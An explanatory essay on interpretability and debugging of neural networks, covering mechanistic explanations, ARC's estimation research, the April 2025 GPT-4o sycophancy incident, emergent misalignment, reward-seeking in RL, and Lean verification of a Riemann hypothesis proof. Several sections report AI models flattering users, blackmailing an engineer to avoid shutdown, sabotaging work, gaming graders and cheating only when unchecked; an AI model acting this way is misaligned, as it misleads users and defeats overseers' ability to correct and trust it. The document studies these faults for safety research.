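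It is unclear whether these networks learn one algorithm or two. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025), which compares four architectures, says only that earlier work "claimed" that two of them learn Clocks and Pizzas. A recent survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), lists as an open question whether researchers should expect a unique explanation, since several mechanisms can fit the same observations. For someone debugging a network, the more useful account depends on the fault. If the network kept getting 70 + 66 wrong, for example, the Pizza account would immediately suggest a cause, while the remainder theorem would be little help.

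### Measuring an explanation by the length of a proof

Nanda and colleagues judged their explanation by how well it fitted the network. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) proposes the stricter measure of how much an explanation shortens a proof that the network works.

Researchers trained 151 small transformers to do nearly the same job as the weather program. Each takes four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and outputs the largest. They average 99.92% accuracy. Their main component is an **attention** step, which gives each input a share of the influence on the output. Each number gets about 3.4 times the share of a number one smaller, and the network then copies whichever number has the most influence. Given 10, 20, 30 and 31, the 31 gets about 77% of the influence. Given 30, 30, 30 and 31, it gets only 53%, so inputs with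 several numbers just below the largest are a sensible place to look for errors.

Anyone can prove how accurate such a network is without understanding it, by running it on all 64^4 (about 16.8 million) inputs. A shorter proof has to use some knowledge of how the network works and assume the worst about everything else.

| What the proof uses | Calculations | Quantities left unexplained | Accuracy it guarantees |
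|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the inside | 140 trillion | 1 billion | 99.92% |
| How the network divides into parts | 34 million | 16,000 | 95.3% |
| Also, that small numbers get little attention | 2 million | 8,000 | 70.2% |

The second proof is about four million times shorter than the first, and the accuracy it guarantees is less than five percentage points lower. It can skip most inputs because a network that is right on certain simpler lists, with at most three different numbers, must also be right on the others. The third proof saves more work by lumping together all numbers well below the largest, but it guarantees a lower accuracy. Further shortcuts reduced the guaranteed accuracy to about 30%.

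Gross and colleagues also found that, among proofs of about the same length, the guarantee tended to be better when the network matched the explanation more closely. A proof's length therefore shows how much the explanation simplifies the network, and the gap between the guaranteed and true accuracy shows how much the explanation leaves out. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) points out that proofs can test any explanation of a network's mechanism, however researchers found it.

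The main obstacle is small errors that have no pattern. Suppose an explanation leaves 100 errors of 0.01 each, some positive and some negative. If they are independent, they mostly cancel and typically add up to about 0.1. A proof that can't rule out the worst case must allow for a total of 1.0. Gross and colleagues had this problem when they simplified four of the network's tables of weights separately. The worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the real one, so the guarantee became worthless. They suspect there is often no short explanation of why such errors cancel.

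They also acknowledge that the proofs gave no qualitatively new insight into the networks. Someone still had to find the explanation by other means, just as Bentley had to find the invariant for binary search before he could prove anything with it.

### Estimating without sampling

One way round the obstacle is to work out what usually happens instead of proving what happens in the worst case. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which helped fund the work on compact proofs, is trying to do this for neural networks in general.

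Developers normally estimate how often a network fails by running it on a sample of inputs. With *N* random inputs, the expected squared error of the estimate is the variance of the output divided by *N*. Sampling is reliable for common failures but nearly useless for very rare ones. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) gives the example of a catastrophe that happens only if three independent conditions all hold, each with a one-in-a-million probability. Its probability is 10^−18, so a sampler would need about 10^18 runs to see it once. Someone who knew about the three conditions could estimate the probability of each separately, with about three million runs in total, and multiply the results.

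ARC calls an estimate mechanistic if it follows from the network's structure and never assumes that untested inputs will resemble tested ones. For example, suppose a network takes 100 yes-or-no inputs, and a rough analysis suggests that its average output is 0. If 100 random inputs all produce 1, sampling would give an estimate of about 1. A mechanistic estimator would count only the 100 cases it had checked and estimate 100/2^100, which is practically 0. If the network does always output 1, there should be a structural reason, and the estimator may change its answer once someone supplies that reason.

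ARC's central conjecture, the **matching sampling principle**, is that every architecture has a mechanistic estimator that is at least as accurate as sampling for the same amount of computation, when given a suitable explanation of the particular network. The explanation may be about as long as the network's list of weights and just as incomprehensible to people. ARC wants an algorithm, rather than a person, to understand the network. If that works, the designer's tools would provide the conceptual margin, and the designer would need to understand only why the tools can be trusted.

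### Thirty-two weights and 432

ARC's *AlgZoo* (2026) is a collection of tiny trained networks for testing this approach. ARC has focused most on the ones that read a list of numbers one at a time and output the position of the second largest.

The smallest has ten weights, handles lists of two and keeps two running values, *p* and *q*. ARC's researchers understood it well enough to write a perfect version by hand. In this version, *p* ends up as the second number minus the first, or 0 if that is negative, and *q* is the same with the numbers swapped. For the list 3, 5, *p* is 2 and *q* is 0. The first position scores *p* − *q*, which is 2, and the second scores −2, so the network picks the first position, where the smaller number is.

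The trained network does almost the same thing, but its weights are slightly out of balance, by about one part in 2,000, so it makes mistakes when the two numbers are very close. From this imbalance, ARC's researchers calculated an error rate of about 1 in 13,000, very close to the rate they measured. Estimating the rate as accurately by sampling would have taken tens of thousands of runs. A good theory should allow predictions like this one, which gives the size of a fault as well as its cause.

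The next network has 32 weights and is right 98.5% of the time on lists of three numbers. ARC believes it more or less fully understands this network, and wrote a version by hand that is right 99.99% of the time. Soares's test of understanding was whether people could write by hand what only trained networks could do before. Finding the second-largest number falls well short of that, but improving on the trained weights by hand is a small step towards it.

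The next network has 432 weights, and ARC has tried hard to understand it without success. It reads ten numbers and is right 95.3% of the time. The researchers have explained five of its 16 running values. One of the five roughly holds the largest number before the latest one. It starts from 0, like the faulty weather program, so it would stay at 0 if every number were negative. The other 11 values are much more densely connected to one another. Using the part they understood, the researchers built a larger network by hand that is right 99% of the time. However, they cannot calculate the trained network's 95.3% accuracy from its weights as efficiently as they can estimate it by sampling. ARC would regard doing so as a major breakthrough. In an August 2026 talk, *Miniature mathematical mysteries*, ARC's Jacob Hilton said that matching sampling on models of this size could still be surprisingly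 difficult.

ARC does far better with a much larger network whose weights are random, so size alone can't be the problem. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) studied feed-forward networks with about 328,000 random weights. They estimate a network's average output without running it, by starting from the known distribution of the inputs and calculating how each layer changes that distribution.

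For example, if the total input to a single ReLU node follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the node's average output is exactly 1/√(2π), or about 0.399. An estimate from 100 random inputs would typically be off by about 0.06. In a full network, the totals only roughly follow a bell curve, and different nodes' totals are related, so the method also tracks how pairs, triples and larger groups of nodes vary together.

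The best versions of the method were roughly 10 to 100 times as efficient as sampling for networks with four hidden layers of 256 nodes, and about 1,000 times as efficient for networks with two. The method did especially well on rare events. With the computing power needed for about 5,700 sampled runs, it estimated probabilities near 1 in 570,000 to within 30%, while sampling did worse than guessing zero. But with eight hidden layers, the most detailed version did worse than sampling.

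The method relies on the weights being random, because random weights contain few coincidences that it could miss. Training arranges the weights for a purpose, so effects that would cancel in a random network may reinforce one another. Wu and colleagues used their estimates to train a small network, and this worked slightly less well than ordinary training, possibly for that reason. In *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, Hilton (2026) compares the result to part of the first step of a proof by induction. He expects the next step, dealing with what training adds, to be much harder. ARC has opened a public contest to improve the algorithms for random networks.

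For trained models, ARC hopes to record structure as training adds it and give that record to the estimator as advice. According to ARC's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), inspecting the finished weights may not be enough, because most cryptographers believe that a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that reading its code reveals nothing more than running it would. In the same post, ARC also says that it doesn't fully understand a single non-trivial example of turning structure into advice, and that continued failure to find one would be a bad sign.

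Paul Christiano, who returned to lead ARC in 2026, writes in *Returning to ARC* that every computation very likely has a good explanation. But he puts the chance that finding explanations is about as easy as finding the networks at less than 50%. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' labour obsolete. If the approach is going to fail, he thinks there is a good chance ARC will find out within a year.

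### Tracing circuits in a language model

Christiano also describes how little anyone can deduce about a large model. He could write a program that generates simple mathematics problems and measure how often OpenAI's GPT-5.6 solves them, but he could not predict the result by analysing how the model works.

Researchers who study large models usually try to explain one answer at a time. Individual nodes are hard to interpret because each may take part in many unrelated computations. In March 2025, Anthropic published *Circuit Tracing*, which replaces the layers of nodes in a model with a second network that is trained to imitate them and is easier to read. This network, called a cross-layer transcoder, has a large set of features, many of which correspond to something a person can name. Only a few features are active at a time. *Circuit Tracing* then graphs which features influenced which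 others as the model responded to a particular prompt.

The method revealed facts about the model that did not show in its outputs. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, Anthropic's summary of the work, reports that when Claude writes a rhyming line, it seems to choose the final word first and then build a line that leads to it. In another case, Claude settled on the number a calculation should reach and then wrote steps that led there. Someone who read only those steps would have taken them for the real calculation.

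It is harder to say how much of the computation the graphs capture. According to Knowledge Atlas' notes on *Circuit Tracing*, the largest replacement model predicted the same next word as the original on only 50% of prompts, so researchers are interpreting a stand-in that often behaves differently from the real model. The method also copies the original's attention patterns without explaining them. A graph can therefore show how information from an earlier word affected the answer, but not why the model attended to that word. One reader of Anthropic's summary suggested trying the method in auditing games, in which investigators look for a fault that somebody else has planted. That would be a fairer test than asking whether a graph looks convincing, because the person who planted the fault knows the right answer.

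### Training networks to be easier to read

OpenAI's researchers tried changing the network itself to make it easier to understand. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), they trained language models in which most weights must be exactly zero, so each node connects to only a few others. To find a **circuit**, the part of a network that does a particular job, they removed as much of the network as they could without stopping it from doing that job.

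On a set of simple tasks, circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with similar overall performance. The researchers also ran the reverse test, removing only the circuit. Performance collapsed, which suggests that the rest of the network had no other way to do the task. The circuits seem to contain nearly everything that matters for these tasks, but the tasks are a very small part of what a language model does.

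*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) examines single weights. In sparse models, a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights can be explained individually, far more than in ordinary models. Since zero weights need no explanation, people can now account for a large share of all the weights in these models. That is encouraging, but it isn't the same as understanding the whole model. Each line of the faulty weather program is also clear on its own, yet the fault becomes obvious only to someone who asks what `best` is supposed to hold.

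Sparse training of neural networks follows the lesson of Raft and seL4 that designers should change a design that is too hard to understand. In Kernighan's terms, it lowers *k*, the ratio of debugging difficulty to writing difficulty. But the models people depend on are not sparse. As a partial solution, OpenAI's researchers train a sparse model alongside an existing ordinary one, with "bridges" that translate between their internal values. If the translation is faithful, a circuit in the sparse model could help to explain the ordinary one.

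### Partial explanations for present problems

Two leading teams have turned away from complete explanations. In December 2025 Neel Nanda, who had reverse-engineered the addition network, and seven colleagues at Google DeepMind wrote in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that their team had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to working directly on safety problems. A year later, Lindsey (2026) described a similar change at Anthropic in *Interpretability team priorities update*. The team had mainly aimed to fully understand the mechanisms of neural networks, but now gives priority to work that could help with safety within about 18 months.

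ARC's researchers draw nearly the opposite conclusion from the same difficulties. In *AlgZoo*, they argue that the field has put too little effort into fully understanding slightly complex models and too much into partly understanding very complex ones. They have a point, since a method that cannot explain 432 weights is unlikely to fully explain billions. But a partial explanation can still be useful for finding the cause of a particular failure, and debugging in Kernighan's sense requires no more than finding that cause.

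Lindsey's reasons are mostly practical. AI systems have already attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators want to know why. They used to learn a good deal from the reasoning that models write before answering, but that reasoning is becoming less informative. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

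## ChatGPT's flattery in April 2025 and other faults nobody wrote

Investigators who want to know why a model misbehaved often have to rely on its answers, a list of what its developers changed, and the dates. OpenAI largely did this in April 2025, after an updated version of GPT-4o began to flatter people. GPT-4o was the model behind OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT, which about 500 million people were using each week. The new version also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Researchers call this tendency to please people at the expense of honesty **sycophancy**.

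OpenAI published two accounts of the flattery. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, came out within days and said OpenAI had focused too much on short-term feedback. The programmer Simon Willison found it "relatively thin". The second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), was much more detailed. Willison (2025) compared it to a good report on a service outage, except that the fault was a "personality bug".

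### How small changes added up

OpenAI starts with a model trained on a huge body of text and trains it further on examples of good answers. It then uses **reinforcement learning**, in which the model writes replies to a prompt, several reward signals score them, and training makes the higher-scoring kinds of reply more likely. The signals cover things like whether a reply is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The weight OpenAI gives each signal shapes how the final model behaves.

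The April update combined several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and recent data. One added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

For example, suppose the main signal scores a frank reply at 0.8 and a flattering one at 0.6, while users' ratings score the frank reply at 0.5 and the flattering one at 0.9.

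| Weight on users' ratings | Frank reply | Flattering reply |
|---|---|---|
| 20% (before the update) | 0.740 | 0.660 |
| 25% (any one change) | 0.725 | 0.675 |
| 30% (any two changes) | 0.710 | 0.690 |
| 35% (all three changes) | 0.695 | 0.705 |

If three changes each add five points to the weight on users' ratings, a developer who tests them one at a time will find that the frank reply scores higher in every test. With all three in place, the flattering reply scores slightly higher. That small margin is enough to make the model flattering, because training keeps pushing it towards whichever reply scores higher. OpenAI often tests adjustments independently and then combines them, though it also evaluates the combined model before launch.

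### Why the tests passed

Those final evaluations generally looked good. OpenAI also ran a trial with a small number of users, who seemed to like the new model. But the trial relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, a kind of data the update had also added to training. If users tend to rate flattery highly, a model trained on their ratings will do well in a trial that counts them.

Some of the expert testers who talk to each new model before its release said that this one's behaviour "felt" slightly off, though they were more concerned about its tone and style and didn't name sycophancy as the problem. OpenAI chose the favourable numbers over the testers' impressions, and later called this "the wrong call".

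OpenAI's Model Spec, a public document about how its models should behave, explicitly discouraged sycophancy, and staff had been discussing the risk for a while. But none of the tests required for release measured it. Failing to test for a known risk is a more ordinary mistake than the one with the weather station's 999, where nobody had written down what they wanted.

### Reverting a fault without finding it

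The update reached everyone on Friday 25 April. By Sunday OpenAI could see something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began to restore the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

| Step | Weather program | GPT-4o update |
|---|---|---|
| Notice the fault | Someone reads the January page | OpenAI did so within two days of full release |
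| Undo it | Restore an older version | OpenAI did so in about a day |
| Find the cause | `best = 0` | OpenAI had a list of suspected changes to training |
| Repair it | Change that line | OpenAI could retrain the model and test it again |

Restoring the old version worked because it behaved better, and OpenAI didn't need to know what had gone wrong to do it. OpenAI described its explanation as an early assessment, and even the causes it suspected were uncertain. For instance, memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but OpenAI had no evidence that it did so broadly.

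Engineers could next retrain the model with one change left out and see whether the flattery stops. Neither of OpenAI's accounts reports such an experiment, and the result could be confusing. In the invented example, leaving out any one of the three changes makes the frank reply win again, so engineers who ran all three experiments could attribute the flattery to three different changes. Each finding would be right in a sense, because the flattery required all three changes together. Even if engineers found the responsible change to training, they still wouldn't know which weights in the finished model produce the flattery.

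OpenAI's main remedies were better inspections. It said that behavioural problems could now block a launch even when the measurements looked good, and that sycophancy tests would become part of the release process. It also planned to give more weight to testers' impressions and to add a trial phase for volunteers. These changes are sensible, but the engineers who prescribed inspections for metal fatigue already knew how cracks grow, and OpenAI had no comparable account of how flattery develops during training.

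### Insecure code and imaginary villains

Flattery is an unsurprising result of rewarding a model for pleasing people. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues found a much stranger fault when they fine-tuned language models (trained finished models a little further) on answers containing code with security holes. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the models learned to write insecure code, but they also began to give toxic answers to general questions unrelated to programming. Researchers call this effect **emergent misalignment**. It was strongest in GPT-4o and in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, a model specialised for writing code.

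Betley and colleagues used two controls. Training on secure code didn't cause the effect, so fine-tuning on code isn't enough to produce it. Training on insecure code that the conversation presented as educational didn't cause it either, so bad code isn't enough. The effect seems to depend on what the code implies about whoever is writing it. Someone who inspected only the code for faults could not tell the dangerous training set from the harmless one.

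Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI then looked for the cause inside the models in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that re-expresses a model's internal values as features like those in Anthropic's circuit tracing. They compared these features before and after fine-tuning and found several that corresponded to misaligned personas, or characters. One "toxic persona" feature controlled the behaviour most strongly, and the team could use it to predict whether a model would misbehave. Fine-tuning a misaligned model on a few hundred harmless examples made it behave well again.

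Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, extended this to four models with public weights. Adjusting individual features while the models ran could make a well-behaved model give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time, and bring a misaligned model's rate of such answers almost back to normal. They also searched a million web documents for text connected with the responsible features and found recurring stories about villains, domination and harmful agents.

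These results suggest a simple explanation. A model learns what villains are like from its initial training text. If it is then trained to produce sabotaged code without an innocent reason, acting more like a villain is an easy way to do so, and it picks up a villain's other habits too. This explains why the effect disappears when the code has an educational purpose, since a teacher who writes insecure code for a class isn't a villain.

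Eroded safety alignment and amplified villainous features probably both contribute to emergent misalignment. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* emphasizes the first in its subtitle, which says that narrow fine-tuning "erodes safety alignment". Vetter and colleagues found that the fine-tuning suppressed features related to safety and to the model's identity as an assistant, as well as amplifying the villainous ones. But erosion can't be the whole explanation, because Wang and colleagues also produced emergent misalignment in models that had never had safety training.

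This is much closer to debugging than anything in OpenAI's accounts of the flattery, because researchers could identify an internal feature and make the fault appear or disappear by turning it up or down. But they explained the fault only after it had been discovered, which doesn't meet Soares's standard of identifying strange failures before anyone observes them. Training on the few hundred harmless examples also presumably leaves the model's knowledge of villains in place, so other training could bring it out again.

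### What average error leaves out

For a trained network, the theory one level above would have to explain how the data and rewards shape behaviour. The most successful theories so far are **scaling laws**, formulas that predict a model's average error from its size, the amount of training data and the computing power used in training. In a typical law, the error is a fixed minimum plus a part that shrinks steadily as these increase. If that shrinking part falls by 10% each time computing power increases tenfold, a thousandfold increase will cut it by about 27%. Developers fit the formula to small runs and use it to plan large ones.

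A developer could predict average error almost perfectly and still fail to foresee a rare behaviour. If the behaviour doubles the error on one reply in a thousand, the average rises by only 0.1%.

Something similar happens in reinforcement learning. Yuchen et al. (2026), in *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models*, tested 13 models and 10 training algorithms and found that they could extrapolate the final change to the weights from a short early stretch of training. Their method made training up to 2.5 times as fast while keeping more than 96% of the reasoning performance, so overall performance seems quite predictable.

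Personality can be much less predictable. In *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas* (Zhong, 2026), a small model rated its own answers during training and received those ratings as its reward. Zhong ran this 60 times, using one of two wordings to ask for the rating. Every run started from the same model and used the same prompts in the same order, but the results all differed somewhat. One model claimed to have human-like feelings, another adopted the persona of a loyal Party member, and a third announced that its answer deserved full marks. Zhong calls this a toy project, and a company's reward signals would leave far less to chance. But when the reward doesn't determine a trait, knowing the starting model and the prompts may not be enough to predict it.

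### Traits that spread

Some researchers have borrowed from population genetics to predict a particular behaviour in a model. A gene's spread depends on how common it already is and how much it helps its carriers. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) similarly predicts a behaviour's spread from the share of replies that show it before reinforcement learning begins, and from how much better those replies score than the alternatives.

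The equation is simplest in terms of log-odds, the natural logarithm of the ratio of a behaviour's probability to the probability of its absence. If the behaviour's advantage stays constant, its log-odds rise by about the same amount at every step. If that amount is 0.01, a behaviour that starts in 1% of replies, with log-odds of −4.6, reaches 50% after about 460 steps and 99% after about 920. One that starts in 0.01% of replies takes about 920 steps to reach 50%. A behaviour that never occurs can't spread this way, because there is nothing to reward.

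A related equation predicts how much the reward itself will rise. The Beam researchers fitted its one constant to a single training run, then compared the equation's predictions with the results of 318 runs. The correlation was 0.79, so the predictions accounted for about 62% of the variation. They also found that changes in the reward function accurately predicted how training would suppress misbehaviour.

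This kind of calculation might have caught the flattery if OpenAI had sampled replies before reinforcement learning, counted the flattering ones and checked whether the combined reward favoured them. But OpenAI would have had to decide to count flattery, and in that case an ordinary test would probably have caught the problem too. The equation helps less with emergent misalignment, because nobody rewarded the models for toxic answers, which came from training on something else.

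*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) presents a more general framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, which measures the pressures that make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning. Teun van der Weij of Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, led the work with colleagues there and at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research. The researchers want to replace verbal arguments about these pressures with numbers, so that developers can address the root cause of a misaligned trait.

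The framework predicts that more varied training, with the same total computing power, favours strategies that work everywhere. Suppose a model has 1,000 rounds of training. If all of them use one environment, a trick that works only there can earn a reward 1,000 times. If they are spread evenly over 100 environments, each local trick can earn a reward only 10 times, but "work out what the grader wants and do it" can still earn one 1,000 times. The general strategy can therefore become dominant even if it starts out much rarer. *Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion with a toy mathematical model, in which enough variety makes **reward-seeking**, or reasoning about what will score well, dominate even when it starts out very unlikely.

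The evidence from real models is mixed. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of a training run without safety training. They taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers wanted another. Later versions sided more with the grader. But vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried to replicate the result on Olmo 3, an open model, and did not find the effect. The difference might come from how long or how varied the two models' training was. With a good theory of training, we should be able to determine whether it does.

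Apollo Research had already responded to this gap by prioritising the study of how such behaviour arises over testing current models, since tests "cannot tell us what the next generation of models will do" (*Apollo Update May 2026*, 2026).

### Removing the symptom and removing the cause

A programmer could make the weather program pass the January test by adding a line that returns −3 whenever `best` is 0. That would remove the symptom for that day, but the program would give the wrong temperature on the next cold day. Starting `best` at the first reading removes the cause, so the program works on every cold day, including those the programmer never looked at.

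Developers can rarely see which kind of repair they have made to a trained network, so they have to infer it from cases they did not train on. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic did this for a fault in its Claude 4 models. In fictional test scenarios, the models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down, or sabotaged a competitor's work. Models from other companies did similar things.

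Kutasov and colleagues considered three explanations. Anthropic's safety training might have rewarded the behaviour by accident, other training might have encouraged it, or the safety training might not have covered situations like these. They concluded that the third was largely responsible. Nearly all the safety training consisted of conversations, but in the scenarios the model acted by itself with tools such as email. They think that in unfamiliar situations the model treated the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and did what AIs in stories often do. It misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, which fits this explanation.

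The obvious fix was to train on scenarios like those in the test. The table shows the average misbehaviour rate across three kinds of scenario. A token is a word or part of a word.

| Extra training | Amount | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Good behaviour in similar scenarios | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| The same, with ethical reasoning | 30 million tokens | 3% |
| More of the same, with reasoning | 85 million tokens | about 1% |
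| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million tokens | about 1% |

The last two rows show equally good results on the test, but the two kinds of training had different effects outside it. Training on scenarios like the test suppressed the misbehaviour on the test without reducing it in separate automated audits. Training on examples where the model advises someone else instead of acting resembled the test much less, yet it also produced better behaviour in a broader assessment.

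Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model, on scenarios like the test, and it almost never blackmailed anyone in the test. But in situations very different from its training, it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which hadn't been trained on such scenarios. Training on scenarios like the test also makes the test less useful, because a low score is then little evidence of how the model behaves elsewhere. Kutasov and colleagues still think direct training is reasonable for a narrow fault, such as a particular trick for getting round a model's safeguards. They avoid it when the failures they can see are examples of a wider problem.

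The advice seems to have removed more of the cause, but nobody can yet identify what it changed. Kutasov and colleagues say they cannot fully explain why several of their methods work. They also do not claim that these methods would stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewarded cheating. They found that more varied safety training helped good behaviour generalise, while van der Weij and colleagues predict that variety can also favour reward-seeking. Both could be true, and the outcome may depend on whether the rewards are right in all the training environments.

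Engels and Nanda (2026) found in *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?* that deleting the bad examples, which seems a more direct way to remove a cause, often works surprisingly badly. They studied a version of Google's Gemini trained only on example answers written by another model, the teacher. This version was confused about dates and blackmailed people in a contrived scenario. For some small sets of prompts, dropping the examples left the fault in place, while replacing the teacher's answers with a different model's removed it. The researchers still don't know which examples, or which characteristics of them, pass on such behaviour.

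AI models can now do much of the trial and error. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had Claude agents develop training methods against ten faults in small models, including sycophancy and deception. For all ten, the best methods also helped on a test the agents had never seen. The improvements generalised when the agents had to improve on three to five different tests at once, but not when they tuned on a single test. Anthropic reports that the methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap to a perfect score, and adds that some faults may be too rare or too new for a test to exist. The agents can therefore save people much of the work of repairing faults, but people still have to suspect a fault before they can measure it.

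The problem remained in December 2026, seven months after *Teaching Claude Why*. Lindsey wrote that month that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

Good behaviour can also have the wrong cause. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (2026) describes a model that could cheat on a programming task by writing code that recognises the tests, but decides not to because a grader would probably catch it. A second model solves the task honestly without thinking about graders. Their answers may be identical as long as the first model expects somebody to check.

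## A 17-million-line proof: checking work that nobody has read

A mathematical proof is unusual because people can check it without knowing anything about its author's motives. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis he had found with Claude. It contained 175,187 files and about 17 million lines of Lean. Reading it at a line a second, without sleeping, would take more than six months. The maintainers of Lean and its library certified the proof the next day.

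Bernhard Riemann proposed the hypothesis in 1859. It concerns the zeta function, which takes complex numbers as inputs and is closely tied to how the prime numbers are distributed. The function equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. Riemann conjectured that every other input where it equals zero has a real part of 1/2.

### Four questions about a proof

Eight days before the release, the mathematics blog Xena published *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), which gives four questions to ask about any theorem that somebody claims to have checked in Lean. The Lean and Mathlib communities answered all four in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

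1. Is the formal statement right? It was already in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, and experts had vetted it. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) describes it, so nobody could have adjusted it to suit the proof.
2. Does the code compile? Dozens of people compiled it and got the same exported file.
3. Does the code prove that statement? Volunteers wrote a separate file containing the statement and nothing else beyond Mathlib. Two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched it exactly.
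4. Is the proof valid? Several proof checkers accepted it, including some that outsiders had written in other programming languages. They worked on an export that contained only the proof, out of reach of any malicious code in the original files.

Checking the proof did not require anyone to read its 17 million lines. According to *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, as a treemap*, two files contain the whole claim and the other 175,185 support it.

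The communities certified only the Riemann hypothesis, but Alpöge's files also prove the same result for Dirichlet L-functions, a large family of functions related to the zeta function. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports that checks of both results at the University of Waterloo finished on 21 November without errors. Four days later, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, posted a rewritten proof less than 1/200 as long.

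| | Original proof | Short version |
|---|---|---|
| Lines | about 17 million | about 76,000 |
| Files | 175,187 | 794 |
| Released | 20 November | 25 November |
| Passed Rubinstein's checks | 21 November | 26 November |

Six checkers accepted the short version, in a run that took five hours.

Rubinstein and Andrew Sutherland of MIT both ran their checks of the original with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Sutherland describes his in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Claude had also found the proof and written one of the checkers. The checking doesn't depend only on Claude, because other people wrote the official checker and an independent one called nanoda, and dozens of people compiled the proof on their own machines. Rubinstein published his scripts, and Sutherland published the exported proof with a digital fingerprint, so a sceptic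 can confirm that they have the same file and repeat the checks.

### One small step at a time

In Lean, a proof is a piece of code, and the statement it proves is that code's type. Here is a complete theorem with its proof:

```
theorem chain (A B C : Prop)
    (h1 : A → B) (h2 : B → C) (a : A) : C :=
  h2 (h1 a)
```

The first two lines state the theorem's assumptions. *A*, *B* and *C* are statements, `h1` is a proof that *A* implies *B*, `h2` is a proof that *B* implies *C*, and `a` is a proof of *A*. The theorem's conclusion is *C*. The last line is the proof, which the checker examines from the inside out.

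1. `h1` needs a proof of *A*, and `a` is one. So `h1 a` is a proof of *B*.
2. `h2` needs a proof of *B*, and `h1 a` is one. So `h2 (h1 a)` is a proof of *C*.
3. The theorem promised *C*, so the checker accepts it.

If the author had written `h2 a`, the checker would have rejected the theorem, because `h2` takes a proof of *B* and `a` is a proof of *A*. The check doesn't depend on what *A*, *B* and *C* are about, or on whether a student or an AI wrote the line.

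Lean's full rules are more complicated, but the checker applies them in the same local way, so a long proof takes more steps than a short one without requiring more insight. The invariant is that everything accepted so far follows from the axioms. If each step preserves it, the last theorem is as secure as the first. For the Riemann hypothesis, according to Sutherland, one checker accepted 1,468,418 declarations (definitions, lemmas and theorems) in 3 minutes and 15 seconds on 64 processor threads. But Yudkowsky's ideal theorem-prover, which searches for proofs by trying every string in turn, could not come close to finding one this long.

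An author could try to cheat by adding the conclusion as an extra axiom, or by using `sorry`, Lean's placeholder for a missing proof. Lean can list every axiom a theorem depends on, and the list also shows any use of `sorry`. Alpöge's theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. One makes statements that imply each other equal, another allows choosing an item from any non-empty collection, and the third allows treating related objects as the same.

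Trust in the result therefore depends on the checker, the axioms and the formal statement. The check would have the same outcome whether Claude reached the proof by insight, luck or an enormous search.

### When two checkers were wrong

The checker is itself a program and can have bugs. In July 2026 a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture passed both Lean's official checker and nanoda, another checker. (The conjecture is that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you keep halving it when it is even and tripling it and adding one when it is odd.)

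Lawrence Paulson, who created the proof system Isabelle, wrote on his blog Machine Logic that he knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that a proof system's own checker had missed (*Why is it all in the kernel?*, 2026). He compared the second checker to a spare car that is towed everywhere on a trailer and also fails to start when the first car breaks down.

Two days later, de Moura's *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026) gave a more reassuring account. The false proof had needed two unrelated bugs, one in each checker. nanoda's developers had already fixed theirs, but the person who ran the test had used a week-old version. An AI system at OpenAI then found more mistakes in the official checker, and nanoda caught all of them. That is some evidence against Paulson's view, though a search for bugs by friendly experts isn't the same as catching a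 false theorem that somebody believed.

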